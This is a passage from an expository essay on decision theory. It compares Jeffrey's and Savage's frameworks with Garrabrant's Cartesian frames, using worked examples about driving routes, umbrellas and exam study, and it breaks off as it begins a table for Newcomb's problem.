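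The most important objection is that a conditional probability measures how strongly an act is evidence for an outcome, not how much the act influences it. Suppose that studying has no effect on the exam results, but that the students who were going to pass anyway tend to be the ones who study. The student's chance of passing could still be 0.8 given that he studies and 0.3 given that he doesn't. Studying would still have a desirability of 70, against 30 for not studying, so by Jeffrey's rule he should still study. But his overall chance of passing is now 0.55 whatever he does, and studying reduces the value of either result by 10, so the value of studying should be 45 and the value of not studying 55. Causal decision theorists, who hold that an act's value should depend only on what it brings about, raise cases like this one against Jeffrey, and the best known is Newcomb's problem.

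Their alternative can use the same algebra. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the agent considers each hypothesis K about how the things she cares about depend on her acts. She averages the desirability of "K and I do A" over these hypotheses, weighting each by the probability of K, where Jeffrey would use the probability of K given A. In the case where studying is useless, the hypotheses are just that the student will pass and that he will fail, and the formula gives 45 for studying and 55 for not studying. The drawback is that the choice of partition matters again. If the student used the same two hypotheses in the original case, where studying does help, he would get the same numbers and wrongly decide not to study.

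Joyce brought the two approaches together in 1999 with a general theorem that gives either evidential or causal decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probability of an outcome supposing that one performs an act. The evidential version uses the ordinary conditional probability, while the causal version uses an operation called imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the act is not performed to the most similar worlds where it is. If studying is useless, a world where the student doesn't study and fails is most similar to one where he studies and fails, so supposing that he studies doesn't raise his chance of passing. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce considers the causal objection and the failure of uniqueness but argues that decision theorists should still keep Jeffrey's theory.

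Broome separates the framework from the rule differently. He thinks the objection may succeed against the theory as an account of decision, but not as an account of how good things are. Even if studying is useless, the student would have reason to be pleased to learn that he was going to study, because this would be a sign that he would pass. Desirability measures how welcome that news would be, and Broome considers this a natural sense of "better" that causal theories can't express.

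Jeffrey tried to answer the objection as well. Joyce recounts in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that Jeffrey first adopted ratificationism, on which an agent should choose only an act that would still look best to her once she had decided on it. He later gave this up and argued that an agent in Newcomb's problem isn't really making a decision.

### Which propositions are acts

Any version of the rule has to apply to acts alone. "I pass" has a desirability of about 93, higher than studying's, but nobody would advise the student to pass instead of studying, because he can't simply choose to pass. In the theory, both propositions are sets of worlds with a probability and a desirability, and these numbers don't distinguish the one he can choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to assessing one's own options from a third-person point of view, and calls it arguably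 a weakness, though perhaps one without consequences.

Jeffrey defines an act in terms of what is in the agent's power, which brings back the causal judgements he wanted to avoid. The claim that the student can make "I study" true is a claim about what his choices bring about. Herrmann objects that the theory, like Savage's, takes the list of options as given. Jeffrey himself wrote that deliberation involves identifying one's options as well as clarifying one's preferences, but his theory represents only the preferences.

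Lepage (2001) looked for conditions on an agent's beliefs and desirabilities under which a proposition counts, from her point of view, as something she could do. Herrmann proposes that an agent takes herself to control a set of alternatives if her probabilities for them follow their desirabilities. If the student learned that the exam would not count towards his degree, studying would become less desirable, and he should also think himself less likely to study. If he learned that his friends were planning a picnic, sunshine would become more desirable, but he wouldn't think it any more likely.

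The proposal uses only the agent's own probabilities and desirabilities. However, her probabilities might follow her desirabilities by coincidence, and Herrmann leaves open whether the condition is enough for control. He also assumes that the probabilities are unique, which Bolker's axioms alone don't guarantee.

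## The Cartesian frame and how a Savage matrix becomes one

Savage and Jeffrey both have the modeller supply the list of things an agent can do. A Cartesian frame starts from that list, and its agent can choose freely from it. Garrabrant and colleagues think this fits Jeffrey's definition of an act as something in the agent's power, although they don't explain how an agent comes to have its options either.

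Let W be a set of worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options, E is a set of columns, and · is the evaluation map, which takes an option a and a column e to a world a · e in W. If A and E are finite, one can draw the frame as a matrix with the options as rows. The worlds that appear in the matrix make up the frame's image, which can be smaller than W. For example, W might include a world where the man has no eggs. No option in the omelet frame leads to that world in any column, so it lies outside the image.

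A and E can be any size, including infinite or empty. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a summary of Garrabrant's terms, lists frames with no options, frames with no columns and one with neither. It also lists a frame with a single option and a column for every world, where the environment determines which world results, and a frame with a single column and an option for every world, where the agent chooses the world.

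*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes an option as a way the agent can choose to be, so an option can be a complete plan, like a row of AIXI's table, as well as a single action.

### A driver and the weather

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. If it is sunny, the seaside road gets her there on time with a good view. If it is cloudy, she arrives on time but has no view, and if it rains, she has no view and arrives late. The highway is fast in any weather. The numbers measure how much she likes each result.

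| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In Savage's terms, the three kinds of weather are states, the numbers stand in for consequences and the two roads are acts. To turn the problem into a frame, let E be the set of states, W the set of consequences and A the set of acts the driver can perform. The evaluation map applies an act to a state, so f · s = f(s) for each act f and state s. The same construction works for any Savage problem.

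The translation also works in reverse. Each option's row defines a function from columns to worlds. The seaside road, for example, takes rain to 1, cloud to 5 and sun to 7. If no two rows are the same, different options give different functions, so the frame amounts to a set of functions from E to W. Savage's acts are also functions of this kind, with states as columns and consequences as worlds.

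Savage's theory requires functions that a Cartesian frame can leave out. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions from the three kinds of weather to the numbers 1, 5 and 7, and under the rectangular field assumption the driver must rank all of them, including one that gives her 7 in the rain and 1 in the sun, which no road does. A frame could have all 27 as rows, and in general the rectangular field assumption amounts to requiring every function from E to W to appear as a row. The definition of a frame allows this but doesn't require it, so the driver's frame can have just two rows.

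A single frame is therefore a Savage decision problem without the rectangular field, preferences, probabilities or utilities. If the driver maximises expected utility, she should take the seaside road when sun is more than twice as likely as rain, but the frame contains no probabilities, so it does not determine which road she should take. The numbers in its cells are only labels for worlds, and replacing 1, 5 and 7 with the names of three colours would give a frame with the same structure. A frame also has no ranking from which one could derive the driver's beliefs, so it has no counterpart to Savage's theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues expect utility to be easier to add than probability.

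Frames allow more flexibility in what the cells can contain, and they provide a way to compare and transform different tables over the same set of worlds. Someone who already uses Savage's theory gains nothing from redrawing a single table as a frame.

### Worlds instead of consequences

The lemonade drinker's consequences had to mention the weather, so the rectangular field included impossible acts. The cells of a frame contain worlds, and a world can include the weather, the road and anything else the modeller wants to track.

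Suppose we describe the driver's worlds by road and weather, so that there are six of them and every cell of her table is different. The frame still has two rows, but there are now 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 functions from columns to worlds. Only eight of them assign each column a world with that column's weather. The other 208 are contradictory, including all the constant acts, since no single world is both rainy and sunny. If these worlds were the consequences, Savage's theory would require the driver to rank the contradictory functions too.

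More detailed worlds also bring frames closer to Jeffrey's theory. "She takes the highway" is now a set of three worlds, and "it rains" is a set of two. Both are propositions, as they are for Jeffrey, and the driver's choice is part of each world instead of only a row label. But Jeffrey's theory lacks the frame's table, which shows that the driver determines the road and the environment determines the weather.

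The modeller still decides how much detail to include. Garrabrant and colleagues allow W to be a set of utilities, as in the driver's original table, where taking the highway in the rain and the seaside road under cloud lead to the same world, 5.

### Exchanging the agent and the environment

Savage's acts and states have different roles, but in a frame A and E are both just sets, and the evaluation map takes one element of each. So each row gives a function from columns to worlds, and each column gives a function from options to worlds. For example, the rain column maps the seaside road to 1 and the highway to 5. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests thinking of the columns as the agent's uncertainty about what the world is as a function of its own behaviour.

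Every frame therefore has a dual, formed by exchanging A and E. This transposes the matrix, swapping its rows and columns. In the driver's dual frame, the agent "chooses" rain, cloud or sun, and the two roads are the columns. Taking the dual twice gives back the original frame.

The columns can represent other people's choices as well as things that make no choices, such as the weather. If the driver's journey depends on which road her brother takes, his two options could be the columns of her frame, and the dual would describe the same situation with him as the agent. The symmetry is also useful in proofs, since any theorem about all frames has a counterpart with the agent and the environment swapped.

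The symmetry between agent and environment ends once probability and value are added. The driver assigns a probability to rain but usually doesn't need to assign one to her own choice, and rain has no utilities of its own. Garrabrant calls it "a bit weird" to give the environment a utility function.

### Duplicate rows and columns

Suppose the driver's table also includes whether she has the radio on and whether it is windy when it is cloudy.

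| | Rain | Cloud, no wind | Cloud, wind | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway, radio on | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highway, radio off | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows are identical, and so are the two cloud columns. The radio and the wind therefore make no difference to which of these worlds results. If we keep one copy of each row and column, we get back the original table with two rows and three columns. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result the biextensional collapse of the frame. A frame is biextensional if it has no duplicate rows or columns, and two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same apart from the names of the rows and columns. Garrabrant and colleagues treat equivalent frames as representing the same situation.

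A Savage matrix never has duplicate rows, because two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same function and so the same act. It has no duplicate columns either, because its acts include every function from states to consequences, so any two states differ under some act. Savage needs this to keep the states for the coin tosses that measure the man's probabilities. None of the man's three acts depends on the coin, so in a frame with only those options, the column for a good egg and heads would be identical to the column for a good egg and tails, and the frame would collapse to two columns. Savage's full set of acts also includes bets on the coin, which keep the heads and tails columns distinct.

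Which columns count as different therefore depends on what the agent can do. If the driver finds a mountain pass that closes in high winds, the two cloud columns now differ, and both must stay. Savage fixes the states before considering any acts, so learning of a new act never changes the number of states. If the columns had probabilities, merging duplicates would mean adding their probabilities. This leaves every option's expected utility unchanged as long as utilities depend only on the worlds in the cells.

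### A third road

Now suppose the driver discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and is not affected by the weather.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Garrabrant and colleagues relate this frame to the earlier one with a morphism, which is a pair of functions. Call the first frame C = (A, E, ·) and the second D = (B, F, ⋆). The function g takes each option in A to an option in B, and the function h takes each column in F back to a column in E. They form a morphism from C to D if, for every option a in A and every column f in F,

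a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

In words, the driver must end up in the same world whether she takes option a in the old column h(f) or the matching option g(a) in the new column f.

In this example, g takes each of the two old roads to itself in the new frame, and h takes each kind of weather to itself. There are six equations to check, one for each old road in each kind of weather. For the seaside road they are 1 = 1, 5 = 5 and 7 = 7, and for the highway all three are 5 = 5. The country road appears in none of them, because g doesn't take either old road to it.

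There is no morphism from D back to C. It would have to map the country road to one of the two old roads, and that road would have to lead to 6 in every kind of weather, but neither leads to 6 in any weather.

The two functions run in opposite directions because a morphism lets the agent of one frame deal with the environment of another. One function maps the driver's choice in the old frame to a choice in the new one, and the other maps the new frame's weather back to a column of the old matrix. In a 2020 talk, Garrabrant also interpreted a morphism from C to D as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This seems right for the driver with three roads, but "strong" has a narrow meaning here.

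A driver who can only take the highway has a frame with a single row of fives. There is a morphism from this frame to the two-road driver's frame, as one would expect, but there is also one in the other direction. In that morphism, g sends both roads to the highway, and h sends every kind of weather to cloud. Under cloud, both of the two-road driver's roads lead to 5, and the highway always leads to 5, so the condition holds. By this standard, the highway-only driver is at least as strong as the driver who also has the seaside road.

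This happens because a morphism preserves what an agent can guarantee whatever the column. The highway guarantees 5. The seaside road guarantees only that the result will be 1, 5 or 7, which the highway guarantees already. The country road adds a guarantee of 6. If a driver assigns an 80% chance to sun and a 10% chance each to cloud and rain, the seaside road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.2, so adding it to the highway raises the best available expected utility from 5 to 6.2. Comparing frames by whether there is a morphism between them leaves out this gain.

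The two drivers' frames are still not equivalent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that biextensional equivalence requires a morphism in each direction, and that going from either frame to the other and back must return every option to one with an identical row. The radio example meets this condition: "highway, radio off" might come back as "highway, radio on", but the two rows are the same. Here, the seaside road comes back as the highway, which has a different row.

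Frames can also be combined into larger ones. Garrabrant defines the sum of two frames as the frame of an agent that can use any option from either. Its columns are pairs, with one column from each of the original frames, and an option's outcome depends only on the column from its own frame. If we take the two-road frame and add a frame whose only option is the country road and whose only column leads to 6, we get three options, 3 × 1 = 3 columns and the three-road table above.

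The pairing needs care when both frames depend on the same thing. Suppose we built the driver's table by adding a seaside frame and a frame for another scenic road, each with three weather columns. The sum would have nine columns, including one with sun on the seaside road and rain on the other. That column makes sense if the roads are in different countries, but not if they run side by side. The sum includes every combination of the two environments, so the modeller has to remove any impossible columns.

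### Chu spaces and games without payoffs

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which Po-Hsiang Chu introduced in a master's thesis in the late 1970s. nLab's *Chu spaces, simple examples* describes the simplest ones as matrices whose entries come from some fixed set. Mathematicians usually take this set to be {0, 1}, so that the matrix shows which rows are related to which columns. For frames, the set is W. Garrabrant renamed them because his interpretation in terms of agents leads to different questions.

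*Chu Spaces* (Pratt 1999) shows that many familiar structures are Chu spaces, including partial orders, vector spaces and topological spaces. Topology already used the backward function in a morphism before Garrabrant applied it to agents. A topological space is a set of points and a list of the subsets that count as open. Its table has a row for each point and a column for each open set, with 1 if the point is in the set and 0 if it is not. A morphism between two such tables takes points forward by g and open sets back by h, and requires that a point x is in h(U) exactly when g(x) is in U. This is the standard definition of a continuous function.

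Because morphisms can be composed, with the forward functions combined in one order and the backward functions in the other, the frames over W form a category. The theory can therefore use many existing results from category theory. A public code repository also contains a machine-checked formalization of Cartesian frames in HOL, a logic used by proof-checking software.

Frames are also familiar from game theory. The usual table for a two-player game has one player's strategies as rows, the other's as columns, and a pair of payoffs in each cell. Replacing the payoffs with descriptions of what happens gives a game form, which specifies the rules of a game without anyone's preferences about the result. A frame is a two-player game form whose outcomes are worlds, and assigning each world a utility for each player turns it into a game. The second "player" is often not an agent, as in the driver's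 example, where it is the weather.

Chu spaces and their connection with games both predate Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Vannucci's *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (2024) connects game forms directly with Chu spaces and traces the link to the early 1990s, when Lafont and Streicher, and separately Blass, described Chu spaces in the language of two-player games. Vannucci first tried to represent all the basic types of game as Chu spaces in 2007.

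In Vannucci's matrix, though, the rows are combinations of every player's strategies, the columns are outcomes, and each entry records whether that combination leads to that outcome. The driver's table would have six rows, one for each road in each kind of weather, and three columns for the outcomes 1, 5 and 7. The row for the seaside road in the rain would have a yes under 1 and a no under the other two. This treats all the players alike and works for any number of them, but it doesn't separate one agent from everything else, which is what a frame is for. His morphisms can also match the outcomes of one game with different outcomes in another, whereas a morphism between frames requires the same world on both sides of the equation.

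Vannucci distinguishes three levels of detail in a game's rules. Coalitional rules specify who can do what, by listing the outcomes that each group of players can force. Strategic rules add how they can do it, and extensive rules add when. Under one of his methods for deriving coalitional rules from strategic ones, a group can force a set of outcomes if some combination of its members' strategies leads to an outcome in that set whatever everyone else does. Morphisms between frames preserve the same kind of guarantee, with the group as the agent and everyone else as the environment.

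Going from the extensive level to the strategic one is routine. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do at every point where the player might have to move, and the table gives the result of each combination of plans. The table no longer shows the order of the moves or what each player knew when moving. Garrabrant describes much of his work on frames as an attempt to go the other way. He wants to know how much one can infer about who moved first and what they knew, given only a table of unlabeled options, columns and worlds.

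## What an agent can make true and what it can respond to

Most models of an agent start with its inputs (what it perceives) and its outputs (what it does). A Cartesian frame lists neither, but Garrabrant derives counterparts of both from the pattern of worlds in its table. The counterparts of outputs are the facts that the agent can force to be true or false, and the counterparts of inputs are the facts that its choices can depend on. Both are sets of worlds, so we can compare them directly with Jeffrey's propositions. The facts that choices can depend on are also related to Savage's composite acts.

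### Ensuring and preventing

When someone speaks, it isn't obvious whether her output is the movement of her mouth or the words. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant avoids the question by counting every fact that the agent can force, however far it lies from her muscles. A property is any set X of worlds. In a frame with options A and columns E, X is

- ensurable if there is an option a such that a · e is in X for every column e;
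- preventable if there is an option a such that a · e is outside X for every column e;
- controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

In the matrix, this means looking for a row that lies entirely inside X and a row that lies entirely outside it.

Garrabrant's main example is someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. There are four worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

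| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

By taking the umbrella, she ensures {ur, us}, the property of having an umbrella, and everything that follows from it, such as {ur, us, ns}, the property of not being in the rain without an umbrella. By leaving it at home, she ensures {nr, ns} and everything that follows from that. Of the 16 subsets of the four worlds, she can therefore ensure seven: the two rows, the four sets of three worlds, and W itself. The seven preventable properties are their complements. She controls only {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, the two properties she can both ensure and prevent.

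Each option therefore corresponds to a proposition in Jeffrey's sense, the set of worlds in its row, and a property is ensurable exactly when it follows from one of these propositions. Ensurability is one way to make precise Jeffrey's idea that an act is a proposition in the agent's power. But it is too broad, because it would count W, the set of all worlds, as an act whenever the agent has at least one option. Controllability is closer to what Jeffrey meant, since it also requires that the agent be able to make the proposition false.

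If the columns describe how the student's result depends on studying, these definitions distinguish "I study" from "I pass", which his probabilities and desirabilities did not.

| | Passes anyway | Passes only if he studies | Fails anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | studies, passes | studies, passes | studies, fails |
| Don't study | doesn't study, passes | doesn't study, fails | doesn't study, fails |

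"I study" is controllable. "I pass" is not ensurable, because the first row contains a failure, and it is not preventable, because the second row contains a pass. If only the middle column remained, passing would be controllable too. Choosing the rows and columns therefore requires the causal judgement that Jeffrey hoped to do without.

Controllability also ignores how likely each column is. If the student had a one-in-a-million chance of failing anyway, he still could not ensure passing. In Jeffrey's theory, by contrast, the probability of passing given that he studies can take any value between 0 and 1.

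Giving an agent more options, or removing columns, never takes away anything it controls. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) proves more generally that if there is a morphism from one frame to another, everything controllable in the first is controllable in the second. He also shows that a property is ensurable in the sum of two frames exactly when it is ensurable in at least one of them, provided neither is the frame with no options and no columns.

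Garrabrant first claimed that the same was true of controllability, but withdrew the claim after Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample in a comment. Kumar's example amounts to two people with faulty light switches. One can always turn the light on but can't be sure of turning it off, and the other can always turn it off but can't be sure of turning it on. Neither controls the light, but someone who can use either switch does.

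### Looking out of the window

Now suppose the person can see the weather before she decides. An option can be a complete plan, so she has two more.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

She now controls four properties. The new ones are {ur, ns}, that her umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, that it doesn't.

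Suppose ur has a utility of 8, us 5, nr 0 and ns 10, and rain and sun are equally likely. Always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6.5, never taking it 5, and taking it only if it rains 9. Seeing the weather is therefore worth 2.5 to her, and the frame represents her ability to respond to it as two extra rows.

The four row propositions overlap. If the world is ur, she may have taken the umbrella because she always does or because she saw the rain, and the world does not determine which. Jeffrey's acts are normally mutually exclusive, like studying and not studying, so the probabilities of the acts in one decision add up to 1. Here each of the four worlds lies in exactly two rows, so the probabilities of the four row propositions add up to 2, whatever she believes.

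One could keep only two of the four options as acts. "I have an umbrella" and "I have no umbrella" exclude each other and cover every world, as do "my umbrella matches the weather" and "my umbrella doesn't match the weather". Most people would call the first pair the agent's real actions and the other two options policies built from them. Garrabrant points out that one could just as well start from the second pair, and then always taking the umbrella would be the policy of matching when it rains and not matching when it is sunny. A frame doesn't treat either pair as more basic. But Jeffrey's agent would be missing two of her four options if she had only one of the pairs as acts.

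Even when a row is a single proposition, its value can differ from that of its option. Suppose she expects to carry an umbrella nine times out of ten, whatever the weather, so that ur has probability 0.45 and ns has probability 0.05. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of {ur, ns} is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, whereas the plan of taking the umbrella only if it rains has an expected utility of 9. These differ because {ur, ns} is also true when she takes her umbrella out of habit and it happens to rain. Learning that her umbrella will match the weather would be evidence of rain, but adopting the plan is not. To give the plan its proper value, Jeffrey's algebra would need a separate proposition that she adopts it.

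### Observation as a supply of conditional options

Garrabrant defines observation by what it lets an agent do. Take a property X and two options, a and b. The agent can carry out "a if X, b otherwise" if there is an option c such that, for every column e,

- if c · e is in X, then c · e = a · e;
- if c · e is not in X, then c · e = b · e.

X is observable if there is such an option for every choice of a and b.

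Rain is observable in the umbrella table with four options because, for any two options, the table already has a row for following the first if it rains and the second if it is sunny. For example, following "umbrella only if it is sunny" in the rain and "no umbrella" in the sun means never taking the umbrella, which is one of the four options. Rain is not observable in the table with two options, because neither row is "umbrella if it rains, no umbrella otherwise".

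Rain is also unobservable in a frame with only the first three of the four options, because she can take the umbrella only if it rains but can't take it only if it doesn't. Rohin Shah, who summarised Garrabrant's work in his Alignment Newsletter, calls the criterion "very black-or-white" because one missing conditional option makes a property unobservable, even if no sensible person would ever use that option. He also gives the example of a neural network, treated as choosing its own parameters. If it can compute any function of its inputs, then it observes them, because its outputs can depend on them in any way.

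Imperfect evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose the person has no window but hears a forecast, and each world specifies the weather, the forecast and whether she has an umbrella. The forecast is observable, but rain is not, even if the forecast is wrong only once in a thousand days. Garrabrant mentions a looser notion that would help in some cases, though he keeps the strict definition. Under the looser notion, an agent can distinguish two incompatible properties if, for any options a and b, it has an option that matches a where the first property holds, b where the second holds, and one or the other everywhere else. Someone who can tell a storm from a clear sky, but whose response to drizzle is less flexible, can distinguish storms from clear skies without observing either.

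If an agent can observe two properties, it can also observe whether both hold, whether at least one holds, and whether either fails to hold. To do a if at least one holds and b otherwise, it first forms an option c that acts like a if the second property holds and like b if not. It then forms an option that acts like a if the first property holds and like c if not. In a Cartesian frame, any property defined from observable ones using "not", "and" and "or" is itself observable, whereas agent models usually distinguish what reaches the senses from what the agent works out.

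Garrabrant's 2020 post gives an equivalent definition of observability, in which a property is observable exactly when the frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one in which every world has the property and one in which none does. In a product, the environment chooses which of two situations the agent is in, whereas in a sum the agent chooses. An option in the product is therefore a pair of options, one for each situation, and the columns are those of both frames together. In the umbrella example, one frame has only the rain column and the other only the sun column, and each has two options. Their product has 2 × 2 = 4 options and is the table for the person who sees the weather.

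Garrabrant describes this as breaking the agent into two agents. One is promised that it will rain and decides what to do in the rain, and the other decides what to do in the sun. Savage's sure-thing principle separates preferences in a similar way.

### Savage's acts as the options of an agent who sees everything

Savage's composite act "f on E, g off E" is very close to "f if E, g otherwise", but Savage's events are sets of states, which are columns, while Garrabrant's properties are sets of worlds. Events correspond to properties if we let each world be a pair (s, c) of a state and a consequence, and let the act f lead to the world (s, f(s)) in the state s. An event E then corresponds to the set of all worlds whose state is in E.

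In this frame, whether a world belongs to E depends only on its column, so "f if E, g otherwise" is exactly Savage's composite act. E is observable if and only if the composite on E of any two options is also an option. (The driver's original table, with worlds 1, 5 and 7, doesn't allow this, because 5 occurs in every column and so no set of worlds corresponds to rain.)

A further result follows from the definitions, though it is not a published theorem. Suppose there are finitely many states, and worlds record both state and consequence. Then the options include every function from states to consequences if and only if

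- every constant act is an option, and
- every event is observable.

If every function is an option, then so is every constant function and every composite. Conversely, we can build any act from constant acts, one state at a time. With the driver's three kinds of weather, for example, we get the act that gives 7 in the rain, 5 under cloud and 1 in the sun by starting with the constant act that gives 1. Since cloud is observable, there is an option that gives 5 under cloud and 1 otherwise. Since rain is observable, there is also an option that gives 7 in the rain and otherwise matches the previous option. With n states, this takes at most n − 1 steps.

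In the umbrella tables, the states are rain and sun and the consequences are having an umbrella and not having one, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 functions from states to consequences. All four are options for a person who can see the weather, while a person who can't see it has only the two constant acts. Savage's rectangular field contains all four functions, so it gives the second person the options she would have if she could see the weather.

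In the omelet problem, one condition can hold without the other. If the man could observe whether the egg is good, his options would grow from three to nine, but none of the nine is a constant act. To have all 36 of Savage's acts, he would also need the power to bring about any consequence in either state, which nobody has.

This also helps to sort the objections to the rectangular field. The objection to miraculous acts mainly concerns constant acts, while Jeffrey's objection about rain and war concerns composites. Gaifman and Liu drop most of the constant acts but keep all the composites, so in frame terms their agent still observes every event.

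If a person could choose from the whole field of acts, her choice would tell us little about her beliefs. When there are finitely many columns and options, and every event is observable, the option that follows the best row in each column is at least as good as every other in every column. For the person with the umbrella, that option is to take the umbrella only if it rains, which gives 8 in the rain and 10 in the sun. She would choose it whatever probability she gave to rain. Probabilities affect a person's choice only when some conditional options are missing, so Savage has to measure them with comparisons between acts that she would never choose if every act were available.

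The restriction to finitely many states matters because Savage's axiom P6 requires infinitely many. With infinitely many states, the result still holds if there are finitely many consequences, since one can then build any act by combining constant acts, one for each consequence. It fails if there are infinitely many of both. For example, the set of acts that each have only finitely many different consequences includes all the constant acts, and combining two of its acts on any event gives another, but the set leaves out some functions from states to consequences.

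### Why nothing is both observable and controllable

The person with the umbrella controls whether she has it, so she cannot also observe this in Garrabrant's sense. If she could, she would have an option that amounts to "no umbrella if I have an umbrella, umbrella otherwise". If this option left her with an umbrella, she would have to be in the same world as if she had left it at home, and so without one. If it left her without an umbrella, she would have to be in the same world as if she had taken it. Neither is possible, however carefully she looks. Shah compares the contradiction to the sentence "this sentence is false".

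The same argument works whenever a column contains both a world with property X and a world without it. Let a be an option that leads to a world without X in that column, and b one that leads to a world with X. Then "a if X, b otherwise" has no possible result there. So if X is observable, the worlds in each column must either all have X or all lack it, which means the environment alone settles whether X holds.

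It follows that no property is both observable and controllable in a frame with at least one column. If X is controllable, one row lies entirely inside X and another entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows and therefore contains a world in X and a world outside X, so X is not observable. If a frame has no columns, the definitions hold trivially, and an agent with at least one option both controls and observes every property. In his later post, Garrabrant shows that frames of this kind are the only exception.

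A related result covers properties that the agent can ensure but not prevent. If X is both ensurable and observable, then every world in the table has X, so X was bound to happen anyway. The row that ensures X puts a world with X in every column, and because X is observable, no column can contain both worlds with X and worlds without it.

The reverse of the column test fails. In the two-option table, the rain column contains only rainy worlds and the sun column only sunny ones, but the person can't observe rain because the environment settles whether it rains and she has no option that depends on the weather. The next table classifies four properties in the two umbrella frames.

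| Property | She can't see the weather | She can see the weather |
|---|---|---|
| She has an umbrella | controllable | controllable |
| It is raining | neither ensurable nor preventable, not observable | observable |
| Her umbrella matches the weather | neither ensurable nor preventable, not observable | controllable |
| It is raining and she has an umbrella | preventable only | preventable only |

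By making rain observable, she also gains control of whether her umbrella matches the weather.

With Savage's full set of acts, every event is observable, and the person can use constant acts to ensure or prevent any feature that some consequences have and others lack. Savage's definitions fix this division between what the person can observe and what they can control, whereas in a Cartesian frame it depends on the table, so changing the options can move a property from one side to the other.

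### The bystander who observes everything

Strangely, under the definition of observability, an agent with only one option observes every property. Suppose a bystander has one option, with a column for each of the four umbrella worlds. The bystander controls nothing, but all 16 properties are observable, because the only conditional option the definition requires is "a if X, a otherwise", which is a itself. If the table instead has four options, one for each world, and a single column, the agent can choose any world. It controls 14 of the 16 properties, all except the empty set and W, which are the only two it observes.

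Garrabrant himself raises the objection that it seems more natural to call the bystander powerless and blind, and to say that an agent who can do anything also sees everything. He replies that the theory of frames is about what choices an agent has, and that in such a theory the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on. Observability describes the agent's whole set of options, not something the agent does, like turning on the Weather Channel. On this reading, the all-powerful agent observes nothing because it could always use its power to falsify whatever it was responding to.

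The definition is consistent, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of "observe". Suppose the person is blindfolded and has an umbrella strapped to her wrist, so that her only option is to carry it. Rain is then observable. Once the umbrella is unstrapped, she has two options and no longer observes rain, although she has lost no information. If the blindfold is then removed, she has four options and observes rain again. Garrabrant notes that gaining options can reduce what an agent observes, but not what it controls. His definition also allows an agent to observe a disaster that prevents the agent from ever existing.

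Savage's composites behave the same way. A set that contains a single act already contains all its composites, since "f on E, f off E" is f. The result about the rectangular field therefore needs the constant acts as well as observability. With at least two different constant acts, an agent who observes an event must have an option that gives one consequence if the event happens and another if it doesn't.

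When the agent has several options that differ in every column, observability comes much closer to observing in the ordinary sense, since she can't have all the conditional options for rain unless her choice can respond to rain. When she has only one option, observability doesn't depend on her observing anything. One hospital patient who can't move may watch the rain through a window while another sleeps. In Jeffrey's theory, the patient who is awake raises her probability for rain to nearly 1, and the sleeping patient's does not change. But both patients have the same one-row frame, and rain is observable in it.

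## What the columns stand for: act–state independence and Newcomb's problem

What an agent controls or observes depends on which columns its frame has. In the omelet and umbrella examples, the columns are easy to choose, because nobody thinks that throwing an egg away makes it rotten or that carrying an umbrella prevents rain. In Newcomb's problem, people who agree on every detail of the story still disagree about what the columns should be, and this affects which option they recommend.

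### Three kinds of independence

Savage requires the states to be independent of the acts. This could mean any of three things:

- combinatorial independence: every option can occur together with every column;
- causal independence: the choice of option has no effect on which column holds;
- probabilistic independence: the choice of option is no evidence about which column holds.

When the student's columns are passing and failing, they are only combinatorially independent of his choice. All four cells are possible, since he could study and fail or pass without studying, but studying raises his chance of passing. If studying has no effect, and the students who study are the ones who would have passed anyway, the columns are also causally independent of his choice. They are still not probabilistically independent of it, because learning that he was going to study would make him more confident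 of passing.

Columns can also be probabilistically independent of the acts without being causally independent of them. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and someone can turn it over without looking. Turning it over changes which side is up, but the chance of heads is one half either way. A column for "the student studies" would not even be combinatorially independent of the acts, since no cell could combine it with not studying.

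A Cartesian frame requires only combinatorial independence, meaning that its evaluation map must give a world for every pair of an option and a column. The definition involves neither influence nor probability, so passing and failing can be the columns of a frame, although they can't be states in Savage's theory.

Frames also don't require a single list of states to serve every decision a person might face, as Savage's theory does, because each frame has its own columns.

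### Newcomb's problem in two tables

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice. If it guessed that she would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside, and otherwise it left the box empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the player knows all this. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

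Newcomb's problem has four possible worlds, since the player takes one box or both and the opaque box is full or empty. Garrabrant and colleagues use the problem as their first example of a decision matrix, with a column for each state of the opaque box.

| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
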